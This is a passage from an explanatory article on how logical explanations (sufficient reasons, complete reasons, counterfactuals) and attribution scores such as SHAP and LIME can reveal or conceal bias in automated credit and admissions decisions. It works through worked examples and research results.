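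Both steps take time proportional to the size of the circuit, even if the decision has an enormous number of sufficient reasons. The test for a biased decision is as fast. It sets the applicant's unprotected facts to true in the filtered circuit and the protected ones to false, then evaluates the circuit once. If the output is true, the unprotected facts were enough by themselves, so the decision is unbiased. Scott's circuit outputs false because all his sufficient reasons include R. Robin's outputs true because one of her sufficient reasons, {E, F, G}, contains only unprotected facts.

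One can test the classifier for bias by setting the protected feature to true in the complete reason, then to false, and comparing the two results. If they are not logically equivalent, the classifier is biased. Simply searching the circuit for the feature's name can give a false alarm. April's circuit, for example, mentions her hometown, but only in a redundant part that doesn't affect when the circuit is true.

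In *On Quantifying Literals in Boolean Logic and Its Applications to Explainable AI*, Darwiche and Marquis (2021) later showed that one logical operation can replace consensus and filtering. For each fact x about the case, it replaces the classifier's formula with "(the formula with x set to true) and (x, or the formula with x set to false)". The second half means that either x holds or the decision would be the same without it. Applying the operation to every fact, in any order, gives the complete reason. The operation is fast on some kinds of formula that Darwiche and Hirth's algorithm does not cover.

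### Decision trees and numeric features

A decision tree needs no compilation. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (Darwiche and Ji, 2022) gives a formula that computes the complete reason in time proportional to the size of the tree. For each endpoint of the tree that gives a different decision, the formula lists the facts that keep this person from reaching it. The decision is guaranteed as long as at least one fact from each list remains true.

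Anna's employer could draw its rule as a tree that checks the certificate first, then sex, then the employment gap. Two endpoints lead to acceptance. One is for men with a certificate, and Anna's lack of a certificate and her sex each keep her from reaching it. The other is for women with a certificate and no gap, and her lack of a certificate and her gap each keep her from reaching it. The complete reason is therefore "(no certificate or woman) and (no certificate or gap)", which simplifies to "no certificate, or a woman with a gap", the same answer we found by inspection.

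The same paper extends the theory to numeric features. A tree compares a number with a limited set of thresholds, so it treats all values between two adjacent thresholds the same. The theory therefore still works if each number is replaced with a label for its interval. Both tests for bias also still hold, since their proofs do not require binary features.

However, intervals can make the complete reason needlessly specific. *Logic for Explainable AI* (Darwiche, 2023) gives the example of a tree that uses age and body mass index (BMI) and returns "yes" for a person aged 42 with a BMI of 28. The complete reason is that the person is at least 40 and has a BMI from 27 up to 30. But the tree gives the same answer for anyone who is at least 18 with a BMI of at least 27, or at least 40 with a BMI of at least 25. Darwiche calls this broader condition the *general reason*.

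An auditor would usually prefer the general reason. Suppose a lender's tree has income thresholds at €40,000 and €60,000 and refuses all women with incomes below €60,000. The complete reason for refusing a woman with an income of €50,000 would be that she is a woman with an income between €40,000 and €60,000. This is correct but makes the rule look much narrower than it is.

### Why a method must find every prime implicant

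Engineers who simplify logical formulas often look for a *cover*, which is a set of prime implicants that together are equivalent to the formula. A cover can omit redundant prime implicants. Darwiche and Hirth point out that a 2018 algorithm for finding sufficient reasons used covers and could therefore miss some of those reasons.

They give the example of a classifier that returns yes if (X and Z) or (Y and not Z). These two prime implicants form a cover, but there is a third, {X, Y}. If X, Y and Z are all true of a case, the decision has two sufficient reasons, {X, Z} and {X, Y}, and a method that uses the cover may report only {X, Z}. If Z is a protected feature, the auditor would then see it in every reported reason and conclude that the decision was biased. But changing Z would not change the decision, because the case would then satisfy (Y and not Z).

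A cover can also hide bias. The first four prime implicants of the admissions classifier form a cover, and people are likely to read these four off the formula. An applicant who is like Robin but has no work experience has two sufficient reasons for admission, {E, F, G} and {E, G, R}, but the cover contains only {E, F, G}. An auditor who used the cover would correctly conclude that this decision is unbiased, but would miss the only sign that the classifier is biased.

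### What complete reasons cost

The main difficulty is compiling the classifier into a tractable circuit, which may be far too large to build. Once the circuit exists, the rest is fast. Searching for reasons directly, without a circuit, is also hard. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) reports a 2021 result about random forests, which are classifiers that combine the votes of many decision trees. Finding even one sufficient reason for a random forest's decision is D^P-complete. This makes it at least as hard as NP-complete problems, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly, though many real forests are easier than the worst case.

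A decision can also have too many sufficient reasons for anyone to read. Suppose a college admits everyone who meets at least 10 of 20 requirements. An applicant who meets all 20 has 184,756 sufficient reasons, one for each way of choosing 10 requirements. A person can state the admission rule in one line, but a computed circuit does not come with such a summary.

Darwiche and Hirth stress that listing the reasons is often unnecessary, because a computer can test the circuit itself for bias. This helps an auditor, who may only need to know whether the decision was biased, more than it helps the applicant, who has to understand why she was rejected. A huge circuit would also be hard to reconcile with the CJEU's requirement that explanations be concise and intelligible.

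Compilation also requires the model itself, not just the ability to run it, so an outside auditor will usually need the provider's cooperation or the help of a court or regulator that can demand the model.

### How far exact methods scale

Computing the complete reason for a single decision tree is practical for any tree people are likely to use, because the time grows in proportion to the tree's size. Random forests are much harder. Ji and Darwiche (2026) report the most useful figures on them in *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI*.

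The first algorithm turns each tree into a circuit, then combines the circuits with a network that sorts the trees' votes. When there are two classes, the middle output of the sorted list shows whether at least half of the trees voted for a class. This took at most about 7 seconds for forests of up to 100 trees, and 324 seconds for the slowest forest of 1,000 trees. But the complete reason can't be computed quickly from the resulting circuits. A second, much slower algorithm produces circuits from which it can.

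Ji and Darwiche tested the second algorithm on 19 standard datasets with between 4 and 34 features. The forests had between 9 and 100 trees, each with a depth of at most four. Twelve of the 19 forests had at least 50 trees. The table shows some of the results.

| Dataset | Features | Trees | Seconds to compile, per class | Average number of sufficient reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iris | 4 | 100 | 4 | 1 |
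| phoneme | 5 | 64 | 288 | 3 |
| ann-thyroid | 21 | 100 | 2,228 | 4 |
| wine-recog | 13 | 25 | 3,155 | 40 |
| ring | 20 | 25 | 512 | 132 |
| ionosphere | 34 | 16 | 455 | 761 |

The slowest compilation took less than an hour per class, and a provider or auditor has to compile each model only once. Listing all the reasons for a decision then took about 77 seconds on average for the ionosphere forest, about 7 seconds for the ring forest, and roughly 3 seconds or less for the other 17 datasets. So an auditor could get complete reasons for a small credit-scoring forest today. Lenders may well use forests with more and deeper trees, and these results do not show that the method would work on them.

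A smaller forest can have more sufficient reasons per decision than a larger one. Decisions by the 16-tree ionosphere forest have 761 on average, while decisions by the 100-tree iris forest have one. A list of 761 reasons is too long for a person to use as an explanation, but a computer can easily check it for a protected feature.

Ji and Darwiche say that other methods can handle forests with more trees but usually look for one explanation at a time. They encode the forest as a logic problem and give it to a general-purpose solver. These methods can be extended to list all the sufficient reasons, because each one must share at least one fact with every minimal set of changes that would reverse the decision. According to *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, this relationship has led to efficient algorithms for listing both. But if the search runs out of time, the auditor won't know which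 reasons are missing.

Complete reasons are harder still to compute for neural networks. Darwiche and Hirth note that researchers have compiled some types of network into circuits. Recent work on larger networks mostly aims to find a single sufficient reason, of a weaker kind than theirs that guarantees the decision only against small changes to the other inputs. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) say that even these reasons are difficult to compute exactly except in networks with tens of non-linear units (the parts that let a network do more than add up weighted inputs) or with few inputs. Modern networks can have hundreds of thousands of these units.

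They deal with this by leaving some questions unanswered. Their method checks each input with a verifier, a program that tries to prove that a change cannot affect the decision. An input goes in one group if the verifier finds such a proof, in a second if the verifier finds a change that alters the decision, and in a third if the verifier runs out of time. This works on networks with hundreds of thousands of units. But if the applicant's sex ended up in the third group, the auditor would have learned nothing about its role in the decision.

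Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, speed up the computation by using approximate bounds on the network's output. For a network that recognises traffic signs, their method took about 7 seconds on average to find a set of 322 input values that guaranteed the decision. The previous best method took 185 seconds and returned 338 values. They also produced explanations for a deeper image network, a type for which they say exact methods are currently intractable. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, save time by merging neurons that behave alike, in a way that ensures any set of facts sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original.

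These shortcuts may return sets with unnecessary facts, although both groups can remove them with further computation. This matters to an auditor because the second test requires a minimal set, meaning one with no unnecessary facts. If a set contains the applicant's sex but might not be minimal, sex may be one of the unnecessary facts, so its presence does not prove that the classifier is biased. But if a set contains no protected features and guarantees the decision whatever the other facts are, the decision is unbiased, even if the set is not minimal.

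The restriction to small changes is a bigger obstacle. In the traffic-sign experiments, Boumazouza and colleagues allowed each input to change by at most 0.01. If a credit model records sex as 0 or 1, a guarantee over such a small range does not cover a change from one sex to the other. Boumazouza and colleagues say their method can also handle discrete features, but their experiments used only images.

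An auditor of a large neural network will usually have to do without the complete reason for a decision. The auditor can still easily rerun the network with the protected features changed, which settles whether that decision was biased. Repeating this for many cases may turn up a biased decision, which proves that the classifier is biased. If it doesn't, the classifier may still be biased in cases that weren't tested.

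## Explanations that give only some of the reasons

A provider that can't compute the complete reason for a decision, or thinks nobody would read it, can give one sufficient reason, list the few factors that counted most, or attach a score to each feature. A provider can give any of these honestly and still not reveal that the decision depended on someone's sex or race. But a single sufficient reason at least proves that the features it lists were enough for the decision, while most scores don't prove anything that definite.

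### What one sufficient reason proves

Robin's admission had five sufficient reasons, and three of them included her rich hometown. Suppose the college gives her only one, that she passed the entrance exam, is applying for the first time and has good grades. This reason shows that her admission isn't biased, but an auditor who sees only this reason can't tell from it that the classifier is biased.

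Suppose instead the college says that Robin passed the exam, has good grades and comes from a rich hometown. By the second test for bias, this proves that the classifier is biased. But this reason doesn't prove that Robin herself got in thanks to her hometown unless it is the only reason for her admission. If there are others, they would all have to include her hometown too.

| Question | The reason has no protected feature | The reason has a protected feature |
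|---|---|---|
| Is this decision biased? | No | Unknown |
| Is the classifier biased? | Unknown | Yes |
| Does any reason for this decision include a protected feature? | Unknown | Yes |

The last row matters to someone like Anna, who needs a "yes" there for the motivating-factor test.

A "No" in the table also relies on a narrow definition of a biased decision, which can miss discrimination through proxies. Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, describe a credit applicant, Yahya, whose decision is explained without mentioning gender. The explanation says that he is single and wants to buy a car, but no single woman in their data borrows for a car, so it fits only men.

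### How an algorithm picks the reason

Sonna and Grastien also set out a simple way to find one sufficient reason. The algorithm starts with all the facts about the applicant and tries to drop them one at a time. After dropping a fact, it checks whether any possible applicant who shares the remaining facts would get a different decision. If so, it puts the fact back. For Robin, it might run like this:

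1. Drop the rich hometown. The other four facts still guarantee admission, so it stays out.
2. Drop work experience. The exam, the first application and good grades are still enough, so it stays out too.
3. Drop good grades. Some first-time applicants who passed the exam don't get in, so good grades go back.
4. Drop the first application. Some repeat applicants with good grades who passed the exam don't get in, so this goes back.
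5. Drop the exam. Some first-time applicants with good grades don't get in, so the exam goes back.

The result is the first of the two reasons above, which doesn't include Robin's hometown. If the algorithm had started by dropping the first application, it would have had to keep the hometown, because every remaining reason includes it. As Sonna and Grastien note, the order in which the algorithm tries the features determines which reason it finds. Her hometown appears in the reason for 72 of the 120 possible orders of her five facts. So whether an auditor gets proof that this college's classifier is biased may depend on the order of the columns in the data.

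An auditor who can choose the order should have the algorithm try to drop the protected features first. The decision is biased if the algorithm has to keep any of them, and unbiased otherwise. *Formal Abductive Explanations for Navigating Mental Health Help-Seeking and Diversity* (Sonna, Momo and Grastien, 2026) applies an equivalent check to a small neural network that predicts whether tech workers will seek mental health treatment. It found a sufficient reason without gender for 864 of 1,257 people. Every sufficient reason for the other 393 predictions includes gender, so those predictions are biased. A provider could truthfully give any of the 864 a reason that leaves gender out, even though the network is biased.

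Trying to drop the protected feature last doesn't reliably keep it in the explanation. Suppose the algorithm tries to drop Anna's employment gap, then her missing certificate, then her sex. It can drop the gap because the missing certificate guarantees rejection. It has to keep the missing certificate because being a woman doesn't guarantee rejection on its own, and it can then drop her sex too. Only two of the six possible orders, the ones that begin with the certificate, produce the reason that she is a woman with a gap. An auditor who wants to know whether any reason includes sex therefore needs all the reasons, or at least several runs in different orders. Several runs may find such a reason, but they can't show that none exists.

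### Principal reasons

An American adverse-action notice has to give the "principal" reasons for refusing credit, but neither the statutes nor Regulation B defines them well. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) discusses two methods that the official commentary suggests for lenders that award points on each factor. A lender can list the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. Neither method tests what would have changed the decision. Barocas and colleagues add that it isn't clear whether lenders use either method.

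This can hide discrimination even if the lender follows the method exactly. Suppose the pass mark is 100 points, a woman scores 98, and the model gives women 4 points fewer than men. As a man she would have scored 102 and got the loan, so the refusal is biased. But suppose she is also more than 4 points below average on each of credit history, income, length of employment and existing debts, and her large savings make up for most of this. Her sex can't put her more than 4 points below average, so it ranks fifth at best, and a notice that lists four reasons leaves it out.

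There are still good arguments for keeping the list short. Models often use many features, and an applicant who sees all of them may not know where to start. Congress wanted the notices to educate people about their credit, and a few concrete reasons probably do that better than a complete model. Short lists also let lenders use complex models, keep those models secret and make them harder to game. Barocas and colleagues accept that someone who finds the full model overwhelming might reasonably prefer a short explanation, even if it means giving the lender more personal information so that it can tailor its advice.

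They object that the lender has to decide what goes on the list, which gives it a new power over the applicant. The law leaves open much of how to choose and compare the factors, so the lender can do this in its own interest. For example, a lender that tells an applicant how to qualify for a loan must assume an interest rate. It could choose the rate that suits her or the one that earns it the most money, and she might not realise that there was a choice. The lender can also leave out a factor that would prompt a complaint.

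Testing the list for accuracy doesn't remove this freedom, because there are several tests and they disagree. One keeps only the facts that the explanation cites and checks whether the model still supports its decision. Another deletes those facts and checks whether the support falls. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that these two tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. In Susan's case, citing only the positive scan passes the first test, because the scan is enough by itself to establish her pregnancy, but fails the second, because her blood and urine tests would still give the same result.

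Barocas and colleagues propose requiring lenders to at least disclose how they generate their explanations. They also suggest exploring a legal duty to act in the applicant's best interests, like the one lawyers owe their clients. Disclosure would help an auditor more. In the example above, it would reveal that the notice lists the largest shortfalls, which are not necessarily the decisive ones, so the auditor would know to ask about the rest. Giving people many more explanations would also help, but Barocas and colleagues warn that this could eventually reveal the whole model, so lenders are unlikely to do it voluntarily.

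### LIME and SHAP

Some lenders may choose their principal reasons by scoring the features automatically. Shanklin and colleagues examine one such procedure, proposed by a US bank, that uses a relative of SHAP. SHAP and LIME are among the best-known scoring methods.

LIME makes many variations on the applicant's file, runs the model on each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, making variations closer to the real file count more. A feature's score is its weight in that sum, so the scores describe a simple stand-in for the model near this applicant. Darwiche and Hirth say LIME can be viewed as approximating a sufficient reason, but the approximation may omit a fact the real reason needs or include one it doesn't. Either error undermines the inferences in the table above, since the missing or superfluous fact might be the applicant's sex.

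SHAP uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among the players. It starts from the model's average output over many people, then fills in the applicant's facts one at a time and records how far each fact moves the average. The size of each step depends on the order, so each fact's score is its average step over all possible orders. The scores add up to the difference between the applicant's output and the average output. Software usually estimates the scores because the exact calculation takes too long.

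A feature that matters to a decision can still get an attribution score of zero. The example below adapts one from *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026). Two banks use models to set each applicant's borrowing limit. There are four kinds of applicant, all equally common.

| Applicant | Limit at bank A | Limit at bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, permanent job | €60,000 | €60,000 |
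| Woman, temporary job | €60,000 | €50,000 |
| Man, permanent job | €70,000 | €60,000 |
| Man, temporary job | €30,000 | €50,000 |

A woman with a permanent job asks bank A to explain her limit of €60,000. The average limit is €55,000. If SHAP fills in her sex first, the average rises by €5,000 to €60,000, and adding her job then changes nothing. If it fills in her job first, the average rises by €10,000 to €65,000, and adding her sex then lowers it by €5,000 to €60,000. SHAP averages the two steps for each feature, so her sex scores zero and her job scores €5,000. These scores put the features in the wrong order, because a man with the same job could borrow €10,000 more, while her own job made no difference to her limit.

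Bank B ignores sex completely. If the same woman applies there, she gets the same limit and the same explanation, with zero for her sex and €5,000 for her job. Nobody could tell from the explanation which bank had discriminated against her.

Exact cancellation is probably rare, but even partial cancellation can push a feature far enough down the ranking to drop off a short list. The problem can also arise when outputs are not amounts of money. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) proves that for any even number of yes-or-no features from four upwards, there are yes-or-no classifiers with at least one case where a feature in one of the sufficient reasons scores zero while a feature in none of them gets a nonzero score.

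### The formal limits on scores

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general result of this kind for methods, including SHAP, whose scores add up to the difference between the model's output and an average or baseline, and which treat features separately when the model does. If the model can be any reasonably flexible neural network, then for any such method there are pairs of models that receive identical scores for a feature but respond quite differently when that feature changes. In the worst case, using the scores to infer how the model responds is no better than guessing. This is partly because the scores depend on how the model treats people very unlike the applicant, as her score at bank A depended on how the model treated men with temporary jobs.

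Their theorem doesn't cover simple models such as linear ones, for which the scores can be reliable. They also found that running the model many times with the feature changed can outperform the scores. So for an auditor with access to the model, a single rerun with the applicant's sex changed is better evidence about her case than her SHAP score.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask whether an explanation reduces uncertainty about the model at all. They compare the models that would give the applicant's output with the subset that would also give the same explanation, and call the explanation informative if the subset is less complex, meaning less able to fit arbitrary data. SHAP explanations are not informative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth. Such a tree could give almost everyone else any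 output without changing this applicant's scores. If the tree's depth has a known limit, the scores become informative. Günther and colleagues prove a similar result for gradients, which LIME approximates.

This is weaker than saying that the scores rule nothing out, since an explanation can exclude some models and still be uninformative by this definition. The proof for trees also assumes continuous features, and sex in a credit file is not continuous. Even so, the result suggests that it would be sensible to ask a provider that issues scores to also state how simple its model is, or to show that the explanation holds for similar applicants. Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that scores without such additions would satisfy Article 86 of the AI Act.

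Létoffé and colleagues propose changing SHAP to measure whether a set of facts guarantees the output, instead of how far it moves the average. A feature then scores zero exactly when it appears in none of the sufficient reasons. At bank A the woman's sex would get the whole score and her job would get zero, and at bank B it would be the reverse. On 11 datasets, the average agreement between the two methods' top five features, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0 to 0.84 and was no more than 0.53 on nine of them. They describe this as essentially no correlation, which seems too strong, but an auditor could not safely substitute one ranking for the other. Their software only estimates the new scores, and for complex models it checks the guarantee only on a sample of cases.

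### How scores mislead in practice

A provider acting in good faith can also produce misleading scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that every scoring method relies on assumptions, which a provider should report with the scores. One is the choice of reference group, since comparing an applicant with all applicants can give different scores from comparing them with successful ones. Another is how to group the features. According to *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026), the score for a group of features does not in general equal the sum of their separate scores. An auditor who suspects that several features together act as a proxy for race therefore can't rely on adding up their scores.

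The reasons given also depend on the explanation method. In a credit-risk study, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), LIME and SHAP largely agreed on which ten features mattered most but not on their order, and LIME's top feature ranked eleventh under SHAP. The four highest-scoring features accounted for 72% of the total score on average, so an explanation that names only four omits more than a quarter. Such a list also may not help people get credit. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) tested lists of up to four features on a dataset of home-equity credit applications and found that 92.7% of LIME's lists and 77.3% of SHAP's named no feature that the applicant could change to get approved.

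A protected feature can also have a low score when outcomes differ greatly between groups. *FairLint-DL* (2026) reports on a neural network that its software trained on US census data. Race had a SHAP importance of only 0.010, but one racial group got the favourable prediction at 56% of the rate of another. Other features probably acted as proxies for race. The SHAP score may correctly describe the network's direct use of race, but an auditor would still be wrong to conclude from it that race made little difference to outcomes.

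Under the usual version of SHAP, called interventional, a nonzero score for sex proves only that the model's output depends on sex for somebody, perhaps not for this applicant, and even then only if the score doesn't come from estimation error. This version fills in the unknown facts as if they were unrelated to the known ones, so if the model ignores sex, adding the applicant's sex never changes the average, and sex scores zero. The observational version takes account of correlations, so it can give sex a nonzero score even if the model uses only income. If women earn less on average, learning that an applicant is a woman lowers her expected income and therefore her expected limit.

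### What a mention or an omission proves

The rules below assume that the provider is honest and calculates the scores exactly, but providers can manipulate LIME and SHAP. A feature counts as omitted if it is missing from the reason or list, or if it scores zero.

| Explanation | If it mentions a protected feature | If it omits every protected feature |
|---|---|---|
| One sufficient reason | The classifier is biased, but this decision may not be. | This decision is not biased, but the classifier may be. |
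| Principal reasons | The provider admits that the feature counted against the applicant, but it may not have changed the outcome. | This proves nothing about bias, because a factor too small for the list can still be decisive. |
| LIME scores | This proves nothing by itself, but it is a good reason to rerun the model with the feature changed. | This proves nothing about bias. |
| SHAP scores, interventional | The model's output depends on the feature for somebody, but the decision may never change. | This proves nothing about bias. |
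| SHAP scores, observational | The feature may only be correlated with something the model uses. | This proves nothing about bias. |
| Létoffé and colleagues' scores | The classifier is biased, but this decision may not be. | This decision is not biased, and none of its sufficient reasons includes a protected feature. |

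## Counterfactual explanations and what they leave out

A counterfactual explanation states a small change to an applicant's file that would have reversed the decision. The toy bank gave one when it said that the refused applicant would have got the loan with an income of €100,000. A SHAP score can show that her income counted against her, but not what income would have been enough. A counterfactual explanation is easy to check, but several different changes might each have worked, and the provider usually reports only one.

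In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed that organisations give a counterfactual with every automated decision, favourable or not, to help people understand the decision, contest it, and see what to change to get a better result next time. Providers can do this without explaining how the model works inside. The three thought that the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation. The CJEU has since held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that it does, and cautiously approved of counterfactuals, so providers now have more reason to use them.

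### How a search finds the smallest change

Training a model means adjusting its internal weights while the data stay fixed. Wachter and colleagues find a counterfactual by doing the opposite: they fix the weights and adjust the applicant's data. The search looks for the changed applicant who makes this sum as small as possible:

λ × (model's output for the changed applicant − desired output)² + distance between the changed applicant and the real one

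The first part penalises missing the desired output, and the second penalises straying from the real file. The search raises the number λ in steps until the output is close enough to the target. The search can get stuck on a solution that is better only than its near neighbours, so Wachter and colleagues start it from several random points and keep the best result.

The distance needs a common scale for features as different as income and age. They suggest dividing the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation and adding up the results. The median absolute deviation is the median distance between people's values and the feature's median value. A change of €10,000 then counts for little if incomes vary widely. Adding up absolute rather than squared differences also favours explanations that change only a few features.

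They tried this on data about law students, using a small neural network that predicts first-year grades from race, earlier grades and law school admission test scores. They asked what changes to these inputs would have given each student an average prediction. The table shows the answers for one Black student, using three ways of measuring distance.

| | Earlier grades | Test score | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
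| Real student | 3.3 | 28.0 | Black |
| Closest by squared differences | 5.3 | 28.9 | White |
| Closest by squared differences, adjusted for spread | 3.4 | 33.4 | White |
| Closest by the distance they recommend | 3.3 | 33.5 | White |

The unadjusted distance gives a counterfactual with a grade average of 5.3, although American averages normally stop at about 4. The recommended distance gives a usable explanation, which is that the prediction would be average if the student were white and had a test score of 33.5. At first the search also gave race meaningless values such as −0.3, so Wachter and colleagues ran it once for each real value and took the closer counterfactual.

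### What a change of race shows

Wachter and colleagues report counterfactuals for five students, which changed race for the two Black students but not for the three white students. They conclude that if a counterfactual changes someone's race, the model's treatment of that person depends on race. They add that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant.

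The positive conclusion holds because the search looks for the closest change. Take the white student with a test score of 33.5 and change only the race back to Black. This hypothetical student is closer to the real one, so if the prediction were still average, the search would have chosen that answer. The model must therefore give different predictions to two people who differ only in race. (If the search stopped at an answer that wasn't the closest, the argument fails, and an auditor should run the model on both hypothetical students to check.)

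The real student's result may not have been a biased decision in the sense used so far. Suppose a college admitted everyone with at least an average prediction. The counterfactual had to raise the test score as well as change the race, so changing the race alone was apparently not enough to get this student in. The counterfactual would then prove that the classifier is biased, but not that this rejection was. Wachter and colleagues also caution that showing that a protected feature influenced a decision does not by itself prove illegal discrimination, since its use may be justified.

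### Three things a counterfactual does not state

Asher and colleagues identify three ways in which a counterfactual explanation is incomplete.

A counterfactual explanation leaves out the background conditions. When the bank says the applicant would get the loan on €100,000, it assumes that everything else in her file stays the same. The bank's statement can be true even if she would be refused on €100,000 with a conviction for serious fraud. If a court then overturned the conviction, she might get the loan. The applicant can't tell from the bank's statement which of her present circumstances it relies on.

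A counterfactual explanation also leaves out other routes to the same outcome, because it describes the model near one person. A bank might explain a refusal differently to someone at the start of a promising career and to a retiree, even if both have an income of €50,000.

Finally, a counterfactual explanation leaves out other changes that would have reversed the decision for the same person. Asher and colleagues call a decision *overdetermined* when at least two different minimal changes, meaning changes with no unnecessary part, would each have reversed it. The loan refusal is overdetermined because either a higher income or being a man would have reversed it. Both explanations are true, so the bank can give only the one about income, which doesn't expose it to a discrimination claim.

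Philosophers usually call an event "overdetermined" when it has several causes that were each enough to produce it, like the object pushed by two forces in *Price Waterhouse*. Asher and colleagues instead apply the word to the outcome that did not happen. The loan refusal is overdetermined in their sense even though it has only one sufficient reason.

### Scott's rejection

Scott, without his rich hometown, shows how much a true counterfactual can hide. The only sufficient reason for his rejection is that he has applied before and does not come from a rich hometown, so two counterfactuals are true:

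- Had you been a first-time applicant, we would have admitted you.
- Had you come from a rich hometown, we would have admitted you.

The second statement proves that the rejection is biased, because it changes only the protected feature. The college is strict only with repeat applicants from poor hometowns. If it gives Scott only the first statement, which is true, he will probably conclude that it is strict with all repeat applicants.

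Spelling out the background conditions wouldn't help Scott. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* describes a method that finds a minimal change, then works out which of the person's other facts must stay the same to guarantee the new result. For Scott, it could produce the explanation "Had you been a first-time applicant, with your exam pass and your good grades, we would have admitted you whatever your work experience and hometown." This is true, since the exam, a first application and good grades are together enough for admission. But it sounds as if hometown is irrelevant to the college's decisions in general. It is irrelevant for first-time applicants with Scott's exam pass and grades, but Scott has applied before.

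The extra conditions are still worth having because a bare counterfactual leaves out so many. The same paper tested the method on 3,755 predictions by tree ensembles, which are models that combine many decision trees. On average, an explanation changed about two features and required about eight others to stay fixed.

### How minimal changes relate to sufficient reasons

Scott's rejection has one sufficient reason, made up of two facts, and changing either fact reverses the decision. More generally, *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) proved that, for machine-learning models, the minimal sets of facts that can be changed to reverse a decision are exactly the minimal sets that include at least one fact from every sufficient reason.

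A change that leaves any sufficient reason untouched can't reverse the decision, because that reason still guarantees it. If a set of facts includes something from every sufficient reason, the facts outside the set contain no complete sufficient reason. They therefore don't guarantee the decision, and some alteration of the facts in the set must reverse it. So the minimal changes are the minimal sets that include something from every sufficient reason. The converse also holds, in that the sufficient reasons are the minimal sets that include something from every minimal change.

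| Case | Sufficient reasons | Minimal changes that reverse the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Loan applicant | Woman with an income of €50,000 | Sex; or income |
| Scott without the rich hometown | Applied before and poor hometown | First application; or hometown |
| Anna | No certificate; or woman with a gap | Certificate and sex; or certificate and gap |
| Susan | Positive scan; or positive blood and urine tests | Scan and blood test; or scan and urine test |

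*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states that a feature appears in some sufficient reason exactly when it appears in some minimal change. An auditor with the full list of minimal changes can therefore apply both of Darwiche and Hirth's tests without computing the complete reason. The decision is biased if at least one minimal change consists entirely of protected features. The classifier is biased if any minimal change contains a protected feature, even if it also contains unprotected ones.

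Anna's case shows why the joint changes matter. Her employer could tell her that she would have got through with a certificate and no employment gap. This explanation is true and minimal, but it doesn't mention her sex. The other minimal change, having a certificate and being a man, reveals the reason she needs for the motivating-factor test.

The rule also implies that a provider can leave protected features out of a counterfactual only if every sufficient reason for the decision contains at least one unprotected fact. If a bank refused all women whatever their other circumstances, "she is a woman" would be a sufficient reason by itself, and every true counterfactual would have to change her sex. Counterfactuals can therefore conceal discrimination more easily when it combines sex or race with something respectable, such as income, than when it depends on sex or race alone.

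### What counts as a small change

When several changes would alter the decision, the search reports the one with the smallest distance from the person's actual data. The recommended formula divides the difference in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation. If more than half the people in the data are men, the deviation for sex is zero and the formula would divide by zero, so someone has to choose the distance between a man and a woman.

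Suppose the median absolute deviation of income is €20,000. Raising the loan applicant's income from €50,000 to €100,000 then counts as a distance of 2.5. If the bank sets the distance between the sexes at 1, the closest counterfactual is that she would have got the loan as a man. If it sets that distance at 3, the closest counterfactual is that she would have got the loan with an income of €100,000. The model and the applicant are the same in both cases, and an engineer could choose either number without thinking about discrimination.

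Counting how many features change avoids this choice but favours certain answers. For example, suppose a first-time applicant to the college failed the exam and has good grades, no work experience and a poor hometown. She would have got in if she had passed the exam. She would also have got in with both work experience and a rich hometown, but not with only one of them. If the college reports the counterfactual with the fewest changes, it will always tell her about the exam and never about the second counterfactual, which shows that the classifier is biased.

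Choosing the counterfactual closest to the real input may not keep explanations short in practice. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* tested an implementation of Wachter and colleagues' method on datasets with 27 features on average. The implementation changed about 20 features per explanation, while minimal changes for the same predictions involved about two. A protected feature among the 20 might not be needed to change the decision, so an auditor would have to restore its real value and rerun the model to check.

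De Lara, González-Sanz and colleagues object in *Transport-based Counterfactual Models* (2024) that simple distances treat features as if they were independent. A search using such distances may turn a typical man into a woman who is 190 cm tall and weighs 85 kg, which reveals little about how the model treats typical women. They argue that such counterfactuals typically hide bias. Even an auditor who deliberately changes sex faces this problem, since the file may still contain proxies for sex.

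### Leaving out what people cannot change

Many researchers want counterfactuals to give *recourse*, meaning advice that the person can act on. A woman whose application is refused can't act on advice to become a man, so software designed to give recourse searches only for other changes.

Methods for generating counterfactual explanations now commonly hold characteristics such as race, age and sex fixed. *FCx* (2026) presents a method that keeps race fixed on the grounds that an explanation cannot suggest changing it. *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints* (2026) fixes age, race and sex in its experiments on two census datasets. *ElliCE* (2026) blocks changes to demographic characteristics and historical records, as in its example of a credit applicant whose age and status as a foreign worker stay the same. Some older tools have no such block, and *From Explaining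 to Enabling* (2026), a paper on insurance pricing, adds a block to two of these tools.

Methods that report a protected feature can score worse for doing so. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, includes a quality measure based on the share of counterfactuals that respect constraints such as leaving sex and age unchanged. A counterfactual that changes the loan applicant's sex would lower that score, even though it would be the most useful one for the applicant's lawyer.

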